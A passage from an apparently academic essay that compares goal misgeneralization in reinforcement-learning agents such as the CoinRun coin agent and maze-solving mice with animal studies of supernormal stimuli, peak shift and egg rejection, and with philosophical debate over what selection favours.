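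Brown and Young attribute the result to convolutional networks, which process a picture with small filters and which earlier research had found to classify objects more by shape than by colour. This may well contribute, but the agents that preferred the yellow gem also had convolutional networks, although of a different design. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that having many combinations of colour and shape serves a similar purpose to using more seeds. That is reasonable for their averages, but it gives less support to claims about a single agent, such as the one trained on the red diamond.

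The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and neither supports a general rule about colour and shape. Which cue an agent follows seems to depend on the objects, the background, the network and sometimes the random seed.

### Decoys that beat the real thing

When forced to choose, animals sometimes prefer a decoy to the real object. Biologists call such a decoy a *supernormal stimulus*. Delius describes a model egg that was clearly more effective than a real herring gull egg. It was 50% larger than the gull's own and had dense, dark speckles on a green background. Its artificial material does not explain this, since standard models meant to imitate real eggs were less effective than real ones.

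A preference like this suggests that the gull responds to features such as size and speckling without comparing the egg with a fixed picture of the right one. It can persist because gulls do not normally meet oversized green eggs. Delius points out that selection has not favoured very precise egg recognition in herring gulls, as it has in some other species. The gulls' readiness to retrieve an egg rose with its size up to twice the normal length, but they also had a weaker tendency to prefer the normal size, which the researchers attributed to fear of the largest models.

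Learning can produce a similar effect. When an animal learns that one stimulus brings a reward and a similar one does not, its strongest response may shift past the rewarded stimulus, away from the unrewarded one. *Endless forms of sexual selection*, a review of how animals choose mates, describes this effect, which psychologists call *peak shift*. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* reports a weak version in bumblebees. After training, the bees visited a new stimulus on the far side of the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded one itself.

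Biologists have also found that some expected supernormal stimuli don't work. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows and predicted that the parents would bring more food. They did not, and the males brought food less often. According to *Tinbergen revisited*, herring gull chicks in Tinbergen's original data pecked more at a model with a black patch, although many accounts of his well-known experiments say they preferred the red patch on a parent's bill.

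Clear examples of supernormal stimuli in agents trained by reinforcement learning are hard to find. *Machine Love* (2023) comes close, describing a simulated agent with a hierarchy of needs in a world where some places are more attractive than others but satisfy a need less well. The agent spends more time at these places and makes less progress towards its higher needs. But the designers built the attraction into the simulation, so the result illustrates what a supernormal stimulus would do but is not evidence that training produces one.

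In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play the game Snake with an added "drug" seed. The agents ate slightly more of the drug than of the healthy seed, although they scored worse overall than agents trained without the drug. The drug gave a surge of reward during training, so the agents learned to eat it through ordinary reinforcement. A supernormal stimulus would have to attract an agent more than the object it was trained on, without ever having given the agent more reward than that object.

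The nearest case may be the maze-solving mouse in Mini's experiments. It often ignored real cheese when the researchers set one number inside its network to a high value. That value may have been a stronger signal than cheese usually produced, but it didn't come from anything the mouse could see in the maze.

Brown and Young's scores could contain a better example, because the 276 pairs include every training object. An agent trained only on a red diamond might score a red cross higher than the diamond. A more direct experiment would use peak shift. A researcher could reward one group of agents for reaching a medium-bright yellow line and penalise them for reaching a darker one, then make them choose between the medium line and a brighter one they had never seen. A second group would train without the penalised line. If only the first group preferred the brighter line, the penalty must have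 shifted the preference. If both groups did, bright objects might be easier for a network to detect.

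## Can changing the training show what a behaviour was selected for?

A test for peak shift would need two groups of agents with different training, because tests on a trained agent can reveal what it prefers but not how it came to prefer it. Likewise, moving the coin after training showed that the coin agent does not follow it, but not why running right was selected. That depends on the reward that running right brought during training. Biologists mostly have to reconstruct such histories, for instance by studying weavers on islands without cuckoos, whereas AI researchers can repeat the training with one feature changed.

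### What running right costs

A consequence test measures what a behaviour earns, and for CoinRun a researcher can do part of it on paper. Reaching the coin pays 10 points and nothing else pays anything. Suppose that the designers put the coin in a random place in a share $p$ of the training levels and at the right-hand end in the rest. An agent that only runs right will hit a randomly placed coin by accident with some probability $b$. Compared with an agent that seeks out every coin, it loses on average

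$$L = 10 \times p \times (1-b)$$

points per level. In the original training $p$ was 0, so the loss was zero and seeking the coin had no advantage. If $p = 0.02$ and, for illustration, $b = 0.4$, the loss is $10 \times 0.02 \times 0.6 = 0.12$ points per level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured $b$ in *CoinRun*. They wrote a simple policy that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. It got randomly placed coins in 55.5% of levels. Using this figure for $b$ would reduce the loss to about 0.09 points. An agent with the standard training got the coins in 59.1% of 50,000 levels. They think the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

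The formula doesn't account for the time a detour to a coin takes or the risk of passing a monster on the way. In the example with $b = 0.4$, an agent that runs right misses the coin in 1.2% of all levels. If seeking coins made an agent die in an extra 1.2% of levels, the deaths would cancel the benefit. The reed warblers faced a similar trade-off when they rejected eggs.

The formula also compares two finished strategies, while training moves from one policy to the next in small steps. Seeking coins may earn a much higher reward once an agent can recognise them, but an agent that has only begun to recognise them may earn hardly any more than before. The losses are also uneven. The average is 0.12 points per level, but the agent loses nothing in most levels and all 10 points in a few. Those few are long, because an agent that misses the coin plays on until it dies or reaches the 1,000-step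 limit. If an ordinary level took 100 steps and every level with a missed coin ran to the limit, those levels would be 1.2% of the total but about 11% of the agent's experience. Training could therefore respond to the failures more strongly than we would expect from the average loss.

### Training again with the coin elsewhere

Only retraining can show whether a loss of this size matters. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Placing it randomly in just 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 of the usual 100,000, made agents much less likely to run past the coin to the end, and larger shares reduced the failure further. A loss of roughly 1% of the available reward was apparently enough to change what the agents learned.

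This supports the claim that training kept the habit of running past coins because the coin was always at the end. It is a removal test, and is easier to interpret than the decline of the cuckoos at Wicken Fen because Langosco's group tested all the agents on the same kind of level with their weights fixed. Any difference between the agents must therefore have come from their training, including its chance elements.

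Shah and colleagues changed the training differently, putting the coin at a random point in the last 20% of each level. The resulting agents collected coins placed anywhere. The coin was always near the end in training, but an agent that ignored it could miss it in almost any level, so $p$ was close to 1.

Running right was still useful in both experiments, because the agent started at the left and the coin lay somewhere to its right. The retrained agents may have learned to run right until a coin appears and then move towards it. Starting an agent in the middle of a level, with the coin out of sight to its left, would show whether it had learned to run right to search for the coin or still ran right regardless of the coin.

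The mouse's habit of going to the corner was harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region at the upper right of the maze and varied the size of this region from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that when the cheese is always near the corner, a mouse can go there first and then look for the cheese, which takes only a few extra steps. The formula for the coin agent does not cover such mixed strategies.

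If a habit exists because of where the reward was, rewarding a different place should produce a different habit. Two studies of cheese mazes allow this comparison. Langosco's mice trained with cheese in the top right corner and later went to the top right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a rebuilt version of the game, usually with the cheese in the top left corner, and their mice went to the top left. The two games also differ in what the agent sees and in other details, so this is not a controlled experiment, but those differences seem unlikely to have swapped left and right.

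Researchers can also change the reward during further training. Armstrong and colleagues let an unrewarded agent explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins. An algorithm then produced two reward functions that fitted the original training equally well, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person could pick out the coin reward by comparing two pictures. An agent trained on the average of the two rewards got the coin in 65.4% of new levels, and one trained on the coin reward alone got it in 71.7%, which suggests that the choice of reward made a difference. However, the researchers tested the algorithm for the company that owns it, and because it is proprietary, other groups cannot easily check the result.

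### Training on the levels that cost most

In CoinRun, 2% was enough, but the share needed varies between games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels, those in which pursuing the proxy can reduce reward, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In two of their three games, the one with cheese in the corner and a version of Keys and Chests, agents with standard training still pursued the proxy until the share was around 10%. In the third game, where the proxy was a dish that usually lay in the same place as the cheese, 1% was enough.

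Standard training maximises the average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied an alternative that concentrates on the levels where a habit is costly. It uses the *regret* of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$, which is the reward that the policy forgoes there compared with the best possible policy:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

*Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. One can picture it as a contest in which an adversary chooses the levels where the agent misses out on the most points. The coin agent lost only 0.12 points on average because just 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin. An adversary that chose only such levels would in effect raise $p$ to 1 and the average loss to $10 \times 0.6 = 6$ points. If it could choose only the levels where the agent misses the coin, the loss would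 be close to 10.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this removes the problem in the ideal case. If training brings the worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible value, the policy's score will be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score on any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes that the policy can observe everything relevant about the level, and a slightly weaker guarantee holds when it cannot.

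The program draws new levels from the ordinary mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores those with the highest regret. It alternates between this search and training the agent on the stored levels. One version, ACCEL, also creates new levels by making small random changes to stored ones. When 1% of the levels in the corner game were distinguishing, all the regret-based methods produced mice that went to the cheese, while standard training produced mice that went to the corner.

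These methods have two main weaknesses. First, they can store a high-regret level only if they encounter one. When the mix contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its random changes could create some. Second, they have to estimate the best possible reward on a level, and normally use the agent's highest score there so far. In Keys and Chests, agents seldom got a high score by luck on levels with few chests, so the estimated regret was too low and ACCEL did worse than standard training. When the researchers calculated the best score exactly, ACCEL worked at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested, even 1 in 100,000.

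Minimax regret is meant as a remedy, but the stored levels could also help explain a behaviour. In the experiments, the adversary usually chose distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the ordinary mix. A researcher who did not know the proxy could look for what the stored levels have in common, such as cheese far from the corner, and so learn when the habit reduces the agent's reward. But a level may have high regret only because it is hard, so the researcher would still have to check whether the agent was lost or was competently going somewhere else.

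### Training on one object and then another

All these experiments change the levels or the reward but still train agents in a single stage. Brown and Young divided training into two stages of 3 million steps, each with its own coloured shape as the goal. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other step.

An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross came to value crosses but kept a strong preference for blue objects and diamonds. To check whether this effect was general, the researchers compared pairs of training histories that differed in one feature of the first object. The agents differed greatly in how much they valued that feature.

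This persistence is less surprising given that the mazes of the second stage contained no blue diamonds, so the old preference did not hurt an agent's performance. Egg rejection in New Zealand's thrushes may have persisted for a similar reason. In both cases, recent conditions alone would give a poor idea of why the behaviour exists.

Early training also affected what the agents learned later. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Although the second stage rewarded it only for reaching crosses, its preference for crosses stayed weak and its preference for red grew stronger. A plausible reason is that an agent that already goes to red things will reach a red cross anyway, so it gains little by learning the shape. The training curves fit this explanation, since performance often dropped when the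 goal changed but did not drop for some pairs of goals that shared a feature.

Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light will learn little about a tone later added to the light. Blocking depends on what the animal learned first, and order mattered for Brown and Young's agents too. When the two objects shared a feature, agents often valued the cross shape much less if it came in the second stage than if it came in the first, but reversing the order made little difference when the objects had nothing in common.

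### Predicting preferences from a training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict each agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, imitates the training of a large network with a very small model. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by its colour and shape. Four colours and six shapes make ten possible features, and a list $\phi$ records which of them the object has.
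2. Represent the agent by ten numbers $w$, in place of the 4.8 million weights of the real network. The value of an object is $v = \phi \cdot Sw$, where $S$ is a table of numbers that sets how quickly the model learns to value each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another.
3. Turn values into choices. The chance of reaching an object is proportional to $e^{v}$, and reaching neither object counts as an option with value 0.
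4. Simulate the first stage of training by changing $w$ in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases $P + \tau h(P)$. Here $P$ is the chance of reaching the rewarded object, and $h(P)$ is a measure of uncertainty that is largest when $P$ is one half. The second term, weighted by $\tau$, keeps $P$ from rising all the way to 1.
5. Simulate the second stage in the same way, starting from the $w$ that the first stage produced.
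6. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, adjust $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ to reduce the errors, and repeat.

The last step fits 57 numbers shared by all 298 agents, including those that trained with an unrewarded object in the maze. When the maze has no unrewarded object, the simulated training stops changing $w$ once the value of the rewarded object reaches $1/\tau$.

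A simplified example shows how this reproduces the effects of early training. Suppose training stops when the rewarded object has a value of 2, every feature starts at 0, and the model learns all features equally fast and independently. Without earlier training, a red cross gets 1 from its colour and 1 from its shape. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, red is worth 1 when the second stage begins. The red cross then needs only 1 more, which its two features share equally, so red ends at 1.5 and the cross shape at 0.5.

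| Training history | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red cross, then blue diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the diamond keeps its value, red gains value, and the cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. Reversing the training order matters only when the objects share a feature. The simplified agent in the second row would prefer a red diamond, with a value of 2.5, to the red cross that earned it reward most recently.

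Some of the real features are easier to learn than others. If the starting value is set to zero for simplicity, the fitted table $S$ implies that training on a red cross puts about two-thirds of the value on the shape, while training on a red diamond puts slightly more than half on the colour. The real agents likewise favoured crosses after training on a red cross and red objects after training on a red diamond.

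In 87.7% of cases, excluding near-ties, the method correctly identified the object that an agent reached more often. Brown and Young calculated this figure from the same agents they used to fit the 57 numbers, but the method's average error was hardly larger for training histories they held back (0.153 against 0.151), so overfitting does not seem to be a serious problem. When they left out the episodes in which an agent reached neither object, the figure was 79.0%. This lower figure probably includes more pairs in which the agent seldom reached either object.

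A version of the method that used only the latest stage of training was right in 77.3% of cases, about ten percentage points less often than the full method. A version that used both stages but ignored their order was right in 87.1%, almost as often as the full method. Knowing what an agent trained on therefore helps a great deal in predicting its preferences, while knowing the order usually adds little. Order does strongly affect some agents, but it adds little overall because many of the histories have only one stage or two objects with no feature in common.

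Brown and Young also fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the preferences of agents with two. The average error was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for the version that used only the latest stage and 0.378 for treating all outcomes as equally likely. Because no two-stage agents were used in the fitting, this result is better evidence that the method describes something real about how preferences build up than the 87.7% figure is. The method has so far worked only for one kind of network, one training algorithm and one type of maze, and it assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features.

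### Which experience produced the behaviour?

Latent policy gradients connect a preference with a stage of training that lasted millions of steps. Testing an agent repeatedly during training can link the preference to a shorter stage. Shah and colleagues did this in a game where an agent earns reward by chopping down trees. Trees grow back faster when more are standing, so the best policy is to leave some. The game never restarts, and the agent continues to learn as it plays.

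At first the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement increased its reward. The reward rose until the agent was felling even the last few trees. In most of the 256 copies of the game it destroyed the whole forest, and it then got almost no reward for a long time. Later it stopped chopping when only one to three trees were left, and eventually it mostly waited until there were at least seven. Indiscriminate chopping spread because it brought reward while trees were plentiful, and it disappeared after the trees had run out. A researcher who had only the final agent would not see that it learned restraint from this collapse.

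In the game with monsters and shields, agents trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200, while agents trained on 25 did not. The experience that changed the agents' behaviour must therefore occur between steps 25 and 100, and is presumably the experience of a world without monsters.

Some methods test the effect of particular experiences by removing them, as D'BEAST does with a driving agent's training log. In CoinRun, each training run took Langosco and colleagues about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so retraining to test each of the roughly 2,000 levels with random coins separately would take about 60,000 hours. Removing those levels as a group takes only one more run, and comparing the agent trained with random coins in 2% of levels with the one trained with none is already close to such a test.

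Even when it is feasible to retrain an agent without one level, the result may be hard to interpret if the agent gathers its own experience. Leaving out the level slightly changes the weights, which changes what the agent does in the next level and so what it learns there. After millions of steps, two runs may differ in many ways that have little to do with what was in the missing level. The researcher would have to repeat the training with several random seeds, both with and without the level, to see whether the difference in behaviour is larger than chance would produce.

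## What if two rationales earned the same reward throughout training?

In the original CoinRun training, an agent that ran right and an agent that sought the coin would have earned the same reward in every episode. Retraining with coins in other places shows what happens when the two habits earn different rewards, but a sceptic could say that nothing determines whether the original training selected the behaviour for going right or for going to the coin. Philosophers of biology have argued about the same problem in animals, where two traits may occur in exactly the same individuals.

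### Green balls and small balls

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, uses a ball-sorting toy to explain the problem. The toy contains several disks with holes that get smaller from the top disk to the bottom one. The biggest balls are red, the medium ones yellow and the smallest green. If someone turns the toy upside down, shakes it, turns it back and shakes it again, only the green balls reach the bottom.

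There is selection *of* green balls, because those are the ones that get through, but selection *for* smallness, because only a ball's size determines whether it fits through the holes. A small ball painted red would still fall to the bottom.

Sober's definition for living things has the same form. There is selection for a trait in a population if and only if the trait causes organisms in that population to reproduce more successfully. Every animal's heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. A biologist could in principle muffle the noise without stopping the pumping, or stop the pumping and keep the noise, and see which change harms the animal. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two genes that always occur together.

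### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini thought this distinction exposes a fault in the theory of natural selection. Evolving Thoughts' *Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini on natural selection* (2010), a blog post whose author had not read their book, gives a rough version of the argument. A frog shoots out its tongue when a fly crosses its view, but we cannot say whether it is adapted to catching flies or small, moving, black objects. We therefore cannot say which trait natural selection worked on.

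In replies to critics written for the paperback edition of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010) accept that there is a fact about which of two linked traits causes an animal's success, and that scientists can often discover it by suppressing one trait and keeping the other. But they deny that natural selection can make the distinction, since "it can't look inside, and it can't run experiments". In their view, selection responds only to a trait's correlation with success, which is the same for two traits that always occur together.

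The claim that hearts were selected for pumping and not for thumping is about what would have happened if some hearts had done one without the other. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think only two things could make such a claim true: a mind that aimed at pumping, or general laws about which traits succeed. Natural selection has no mind, and they doubt such laws exist, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on the creature and its surroundings.

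Sober replies that selection does not have to distinguish between the traits, because only one of them causes success. The toy cannot recognise size, but size still determines which balls fall. He also thinks biology has general rules of the kind Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini want. For example, if a population mates at random, sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, and males outnumber females, there will be selection for producing daughters.

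Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that Sober's definition makes the theory empty. If "selected for" just means "causes success", then causing success cannot explain why a trait was selected for, any more than being unmarried explains why someone is a bachelor. They are right that a definition explains nothing. But biologists mainly want to explain why animals have a trait *now*, and its success in earlier generations can explain that. Sober calls a trait an adaptation for doing something if it evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it did that thing. Explaining a current trait by its past success therefore doesn't seem circular.

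In CoinRun, the objection is weaker still. The reward function is a general rule that determines what would score even in levels no agent has played, so it supports the kind of "what if" claim that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini ask for. The designers' wishes affect training only as far as they are written into the code, so asking the designers what they wanted would not settle what was rewarded, as Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say asking a breeder does in artificial selection. If the designers had meant to reward the coin but a bug had rewarded the wall instead, the agent would have been trained to reach the wall.

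### What the program pays for

In the original levels, the coin was beside the wall at the end of the level, but the program rewarded the agent only for touching the coin. An agent that ran right would score nothing if someone removed the coin and left the wall, but it would still score 10 if someone removed the wall and left the coin. By Sober's criterion, touching the coin is therefore the selected effect of running right, even though the policy steers by something else. Similarly, a thin edge of shell prompts gulls to carry the shell away, but the benefit is that crows find fewer chicks.

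This only partly answers the sceptic. The causal criterion separates two effects of one behaviour, reaching the coin and reaching the wall, but not two policies that both reach the coin. A policy that seeks coins would have reached the coin just as often as one that runs right, and the program would have rewarded both equally. Running right was selected in the sense that training kept it because it earned reward, but the reward did not favour it over seeking coins.

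The claim that training selected running right as a means to the coin is compatible with the claim that the behaviour was selected for touching the coin. The first names the behaviour and the second names its effect, and both fit into one sentence of the kind Sober uses for adaptations: training kept running right because it led to touching the coin. A real rival would be that moving right earned reward in itself, as it would if the designers had given a small reward for every step to the right. The table compares what each claim predicts.

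| Change | Selected for touching the coin | Running right selected as a means to the coin | Moving right rewarded in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train with every coin at the left and the agent starting at the right | Learns to go left | Learns to go left | Still learns to go right |
| Train with a coin that pays nothing | Has no reason to learn to go right | Has no reason to learn to go right | Still learns to go right |
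| Move the coin after training | No prediction | Keeps running right | Keeps running right |

The two middle columns differ only in the last row, and they do not conflict there. Saying that coin contact was the selected effect leaves open how the trained agent navigates, whereas saying that training selected running right also describes what the agent learned. Langosco's experiments with moved coins support that description.

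The remaining disagreement is about words. When the agent runs past a moved coin, someone who stresses the coin may call this a mistake, while someone who stresses running right may say the agent is doing exactly what it learned to do. Changing the levels or the training could not show which of them is right, because both expect the same behaviour in every case.

### The toad and the cardboard strip

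A hungry toad will snap at a small strip of cardboard that moves past it like a worm. Jörg-Peter Ewert, who studied how the toad's brain controls this behaviour, used such dummies to find out which shapes and movements trigger it. In *Eliminate the Middletoad!* (1987), a commentary on Ewert's work, Dennett remarks that toads will keep striking at dummies indefinitely.

By the causal criterion, getting food is clearly the selected effect of the toad's snapping, because that is how snapping helped its ancestors. A toad that caught only cardboard would starve. The cue that controls snapping is a certain combination of shape and movement. It is less clear whether the toad mistakes the cardboard strip for prey or correctly detects a small moving thing.

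Ewert described the firing of one type of nerve cell in toads as "stimulus recognized as prey". Dennett thinks Ewert had practical reasons for choosing this label. Recording which shapes and movements make the cell fire can rule out some labels but leaves others open. "Prey" is a sensible choice because the firing normally leads the toad to respond appropriately to prey. Nothing in the toad has to interpret the signal, since the connection between signal and strike evolved long ago.

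Dennett makes the same point about the coin tester in a vending machine. Bennett (1993) summarises the example in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. A machine built to take American quarters also accepts a Panamanian coin, the quarter-balboa. In the United States the Panamanian coin counts as a fake, but after the machine moves to Panama the American one does. Dennett (1993) says in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* there is "no deep fact of the matter" about which of its rejections are errors, because that depends on what its users want. He holds that animals and people differ from the machine only in complexity, and that claims about what evolution selected a trait for also involve some interpretation.

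Bennett agrees that some questions of this kind have no answer, but he thinks an animal's other behaviour can settle many of them. Suppose an animal snaps at flies and sometimes at bits of bark blown past by the wind. It may always think it is getting a fly, and sometimes be wrong, or it may always think, correctly, that it is getting something small and dark. For Bennett, if the animal also catches flies in other ways but passes up every other chance to eat bark, there is good reason to say that it is after flies and mistook the bark for one. If one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, there is no need to credit the animal with thoughts at all.

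The coin agent runs, jumps over pits and avoids enemies, so it does more than make one fixed movement. But these actions all get it further to the right, whether or not that gets it to the coin. In Armstrong's experiment, the agent that kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it, did nothing that would have got it the coin. By Bennett's test, this counts against the idea that the agent is pursuing the coin but mistaken about where it is.

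Dennett is probably right that some indeterminacy remains, but it is harmless as long as the competing descriptions predict the same behaviour everywhere. If they predict different behaviour in some level that a researcher could build, there is an answer that the researcher doesn't know yet. For example, it is still unknown whether Langosco's mouse heads for the corner of the maze or for a region of the screen, but a level that puts the two in different places could test this.

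Millikan (2021) argues in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that doubts about what selection or learning favoured are "local, not holistic". We may be unsure whether a toad's snapping is for catching worms or for catching small edible animals, but that gives us no reason to wonder whether it is for attracting a mate.

### Inferring what an agent pursues

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour, has a similar problem because many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that new experiments can remove from ambiguity that they cannot.

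They assume that the agent always acts in the best possible way for some fixed reward function $R$. If a researcher watches it follow a policy $\pi$ in an environment $E$, the reward functions that remain possible are

$$K(E,\pi) = \{R : \pi \text{ is an optimal policy for } R \text{ in } E\}.$$

After several environments, only the reward functions that fit all of them remain:

$$K(E_1,\pi_1) \cap K(E_2,\pi_2) \cap \dots \cap K(E_n,\pi_n).$$

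*Experimental unidentifiability* means that this set still contains reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a grid with walls always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. The agent may value only $x$, or it may also value another square $y$ a little and pass through $y$ when that does not lengthen the trip. Moving the walls can distinguish these cases. In one of their layouts, $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, and the agent goes to $y$.

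Such a choice also gives information about how much the agent values each square. Suppose that every step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a fifth, which is the rate that Amin and Singh use in their simulations. An agent that is 4 steps from $y$ and 11 from $x$, and stays where it arrives, will prefer $y$ if

$$0.8^4 R(y) > 0.8^{11} R(x),$$

which means if $y$ is worth more than about 21% of $x$.

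*Representational unidentifiability* remains no matter how many environments the researcher tries. In Amin and Singh's setting, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every reward, never changes what the agent does. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four squares therefore lead to the same behavior as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Amin and Singh compare the difference to counting in dollars or cents, and consider it superficial.

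Adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if the agent receives that constant no matter what it does. In CoinRun, touching the coin ends the episode. If the designers added 1 point for every step, an agent could earn far more than the coin's 10 points by staying alive and avoiding the coin. The result therefore applies to a game like this only if the same constant is also added for the time after the episode ends.

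A more serious case is an agent with the same reward everywhere. Every policy is equally good for such an agent, so it might happen to behave exactly like one that seeks coins. No series of experiments can rule this out. Amin and Singh require their method to find the right answer only for agents that are not indifferent.

If the researcher has complete control over where each action leads, a few experiments are enough. The researcher first offers the agent choices between pairs of squares. One environment can contain many such choices, so each experiment halves the number of squares that might be the best. With 100 squares, the researcher can find the best in seven experiments, and the same procedure finds the worst. The researcher then makes the agent choose between staying on a given square and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst. Adjusting the odds until the agent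 is close to indifferent shows how much it values that square.

Real experimenters seldom have this much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried 100 mazes one at a time, with various settings of a standard method. Even the best combination of maze and settings misjudged the value of some square by more than 5 on average. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that most earlier methods aimed only to imitate the agent's behaviour in the environments at hand, so they did not need to resolve the ambiguity.

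The same description fits Langosco's experiments. On the training levels, the agent's goal could have been to reach the coin, to reach the wall or to get as far right as possible. Moving the coin showed that the coin was an unlikely goal, and making the wall permeable showed the same for the wall. Neither test could show whether the agent values the far right at 10 or at 1, but this difference does not matter.

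These results concern the goal that best summarises a trained agent's behaviour, not the reward used in training, which would misdescribe the coin agent's goal. The assumption of perfect behaviour is also a problem. The yellow-line agent sometimes missed a line because shrinking the picture had erased it, and anyone who assumed perfect behaviour would wrongly conclude that the agent was not seeking the line. The assumption of a fixed reward is doubtful for the mouse in Mini's experiments, which seemed to pursue the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others.

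### Why the agent learned to run right

If running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward, something other than reward must explain why the agent learned to run right. Machine-learning researchers call this *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its training procedure to arrive at one solution rather than another when the training data allow both.

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn real skills, and some proxy must correlate with reward in training but not afterwards. They think the outcome depends mainly on inductive bias, because most complex tasks meet both conditions.

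Extending Sober's toy shows the difference between selection and bias. Suppose some of the small balls are blue, and whoever filled the toy put in nine small green balls for every blue one. Most of the balls at the bottom will be green. The holes explain why all the balls there are small, but only the original mix of colors explains why most are green. In CoinRun, the reward explains why the trained agent has a policy that reaches coins at the end of a level, while inductive bias explains why it has that policy rather than another that earns the same reward. Dennett similarly says that natural selection can only filter. It will select a suitable variant if one arises, but nothing guarantees that one will.

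The CoinRun agent probably learned to run right because that was quicker to learn than following the coin. At the start of training, almost any increase in the chance of pressing "right" brings the agent closer to the coin, whatever is on the screen. To follow the coin, the network must first learn to recognise it among enemies, platforms and backgrounds. By the time it could do so, running right would already be earning most of the available reward, so using the coin as well would add little. The blocking-like effect in Brown and Young's agents may have the same cause.

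Such a bias can be weak or strong. Among agents choosing between a red and a green line, those with a clear preference split about evenly, so the bias did not strongly favour either colour channel and each agent's preference was due to chance. In CoinRun, the same habit recurred across seeds, which suggests a stronger bias.

The amount of contrary reward needed to overcome a habit roughly measures the bias behind it. By this measure, the mice in Abdel Sadek's experiments were more biased towards corners than the coin agent was towards running right, since the habit had to be penalised in about 10% of levels, against 2% in CoinRun. The two percentages are not directly comparable, though, because the games, the networks and the reward lost per mistake also differed.

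"Inductive bias" can easily become an empty explanation. Saying that the agent learned to run right because its network was biased towards running right only restates the result. The explanation has content if it predicts something new, such as that agents will follow coins more often if the coins are easier to see. A researcher could test this by making the coin much larger and brighter in training but leaving it at the right-hand end of every level, so that running right and following the coin would still earn the same reward. If the new agents followed the large, bright coin when it was moved, and agents trained on ordinary coins did not, then the original agents probably ran right partly because the ordinary coin was hard to recognise.

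## How can such a test mislead?

The test with a large, bright coin could give a wrong answer. A retrained agent might head for the moved coin but fall into a pit on the way, and a researcher who only counted the coins it collected would think it indifferent to them. The agent might also fail because it had never seen a coin in that place, and the researcher would then learn little about its goal. Biologists have had both problems in tests with dummies, and others with how often they showed each dummy and to how many animals.

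### Unable or indifferent

Oriental reed warblers in eastern China often find cuckoo eggs in their nests. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Contrasting effects of egg size and appearance on egg recognition and rejection*, put one clay model egg into each of 404 nests. The models were plain pale blue or spotted like the warblers' own eggs, and came in three sizes. Medium models were close in size to a real warbler egg, large ones had 67% more volume, and small ones had half the volume. If warblers recognise a foreign egg by its size, they should reject large and small models more often than medium ones. They rejected small models about as often as medium ones, and large models less often (p = 0.002).

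These warblers have small bills and usually get rid of an egg by pecking a hole in it, which is hard to do with a clay model. Li and colleagues therefore filmed 76 nests for eight hours each, and counted strong, repeated pecking as a sign that the bird had recognised the model. Warblers pecked the model in 84.8% of the filmed nests but managed to reject it in only 69.7% (p = 0.06). The share of nests with pecking did not differ significantly between model sizes, but while the cameras were running, the birds ejected 14 of the 50 small and medium models and none of the 24 large ones. Someone who only checked the nests, without filming them, might conclude that a large egg does not bother a warbler.

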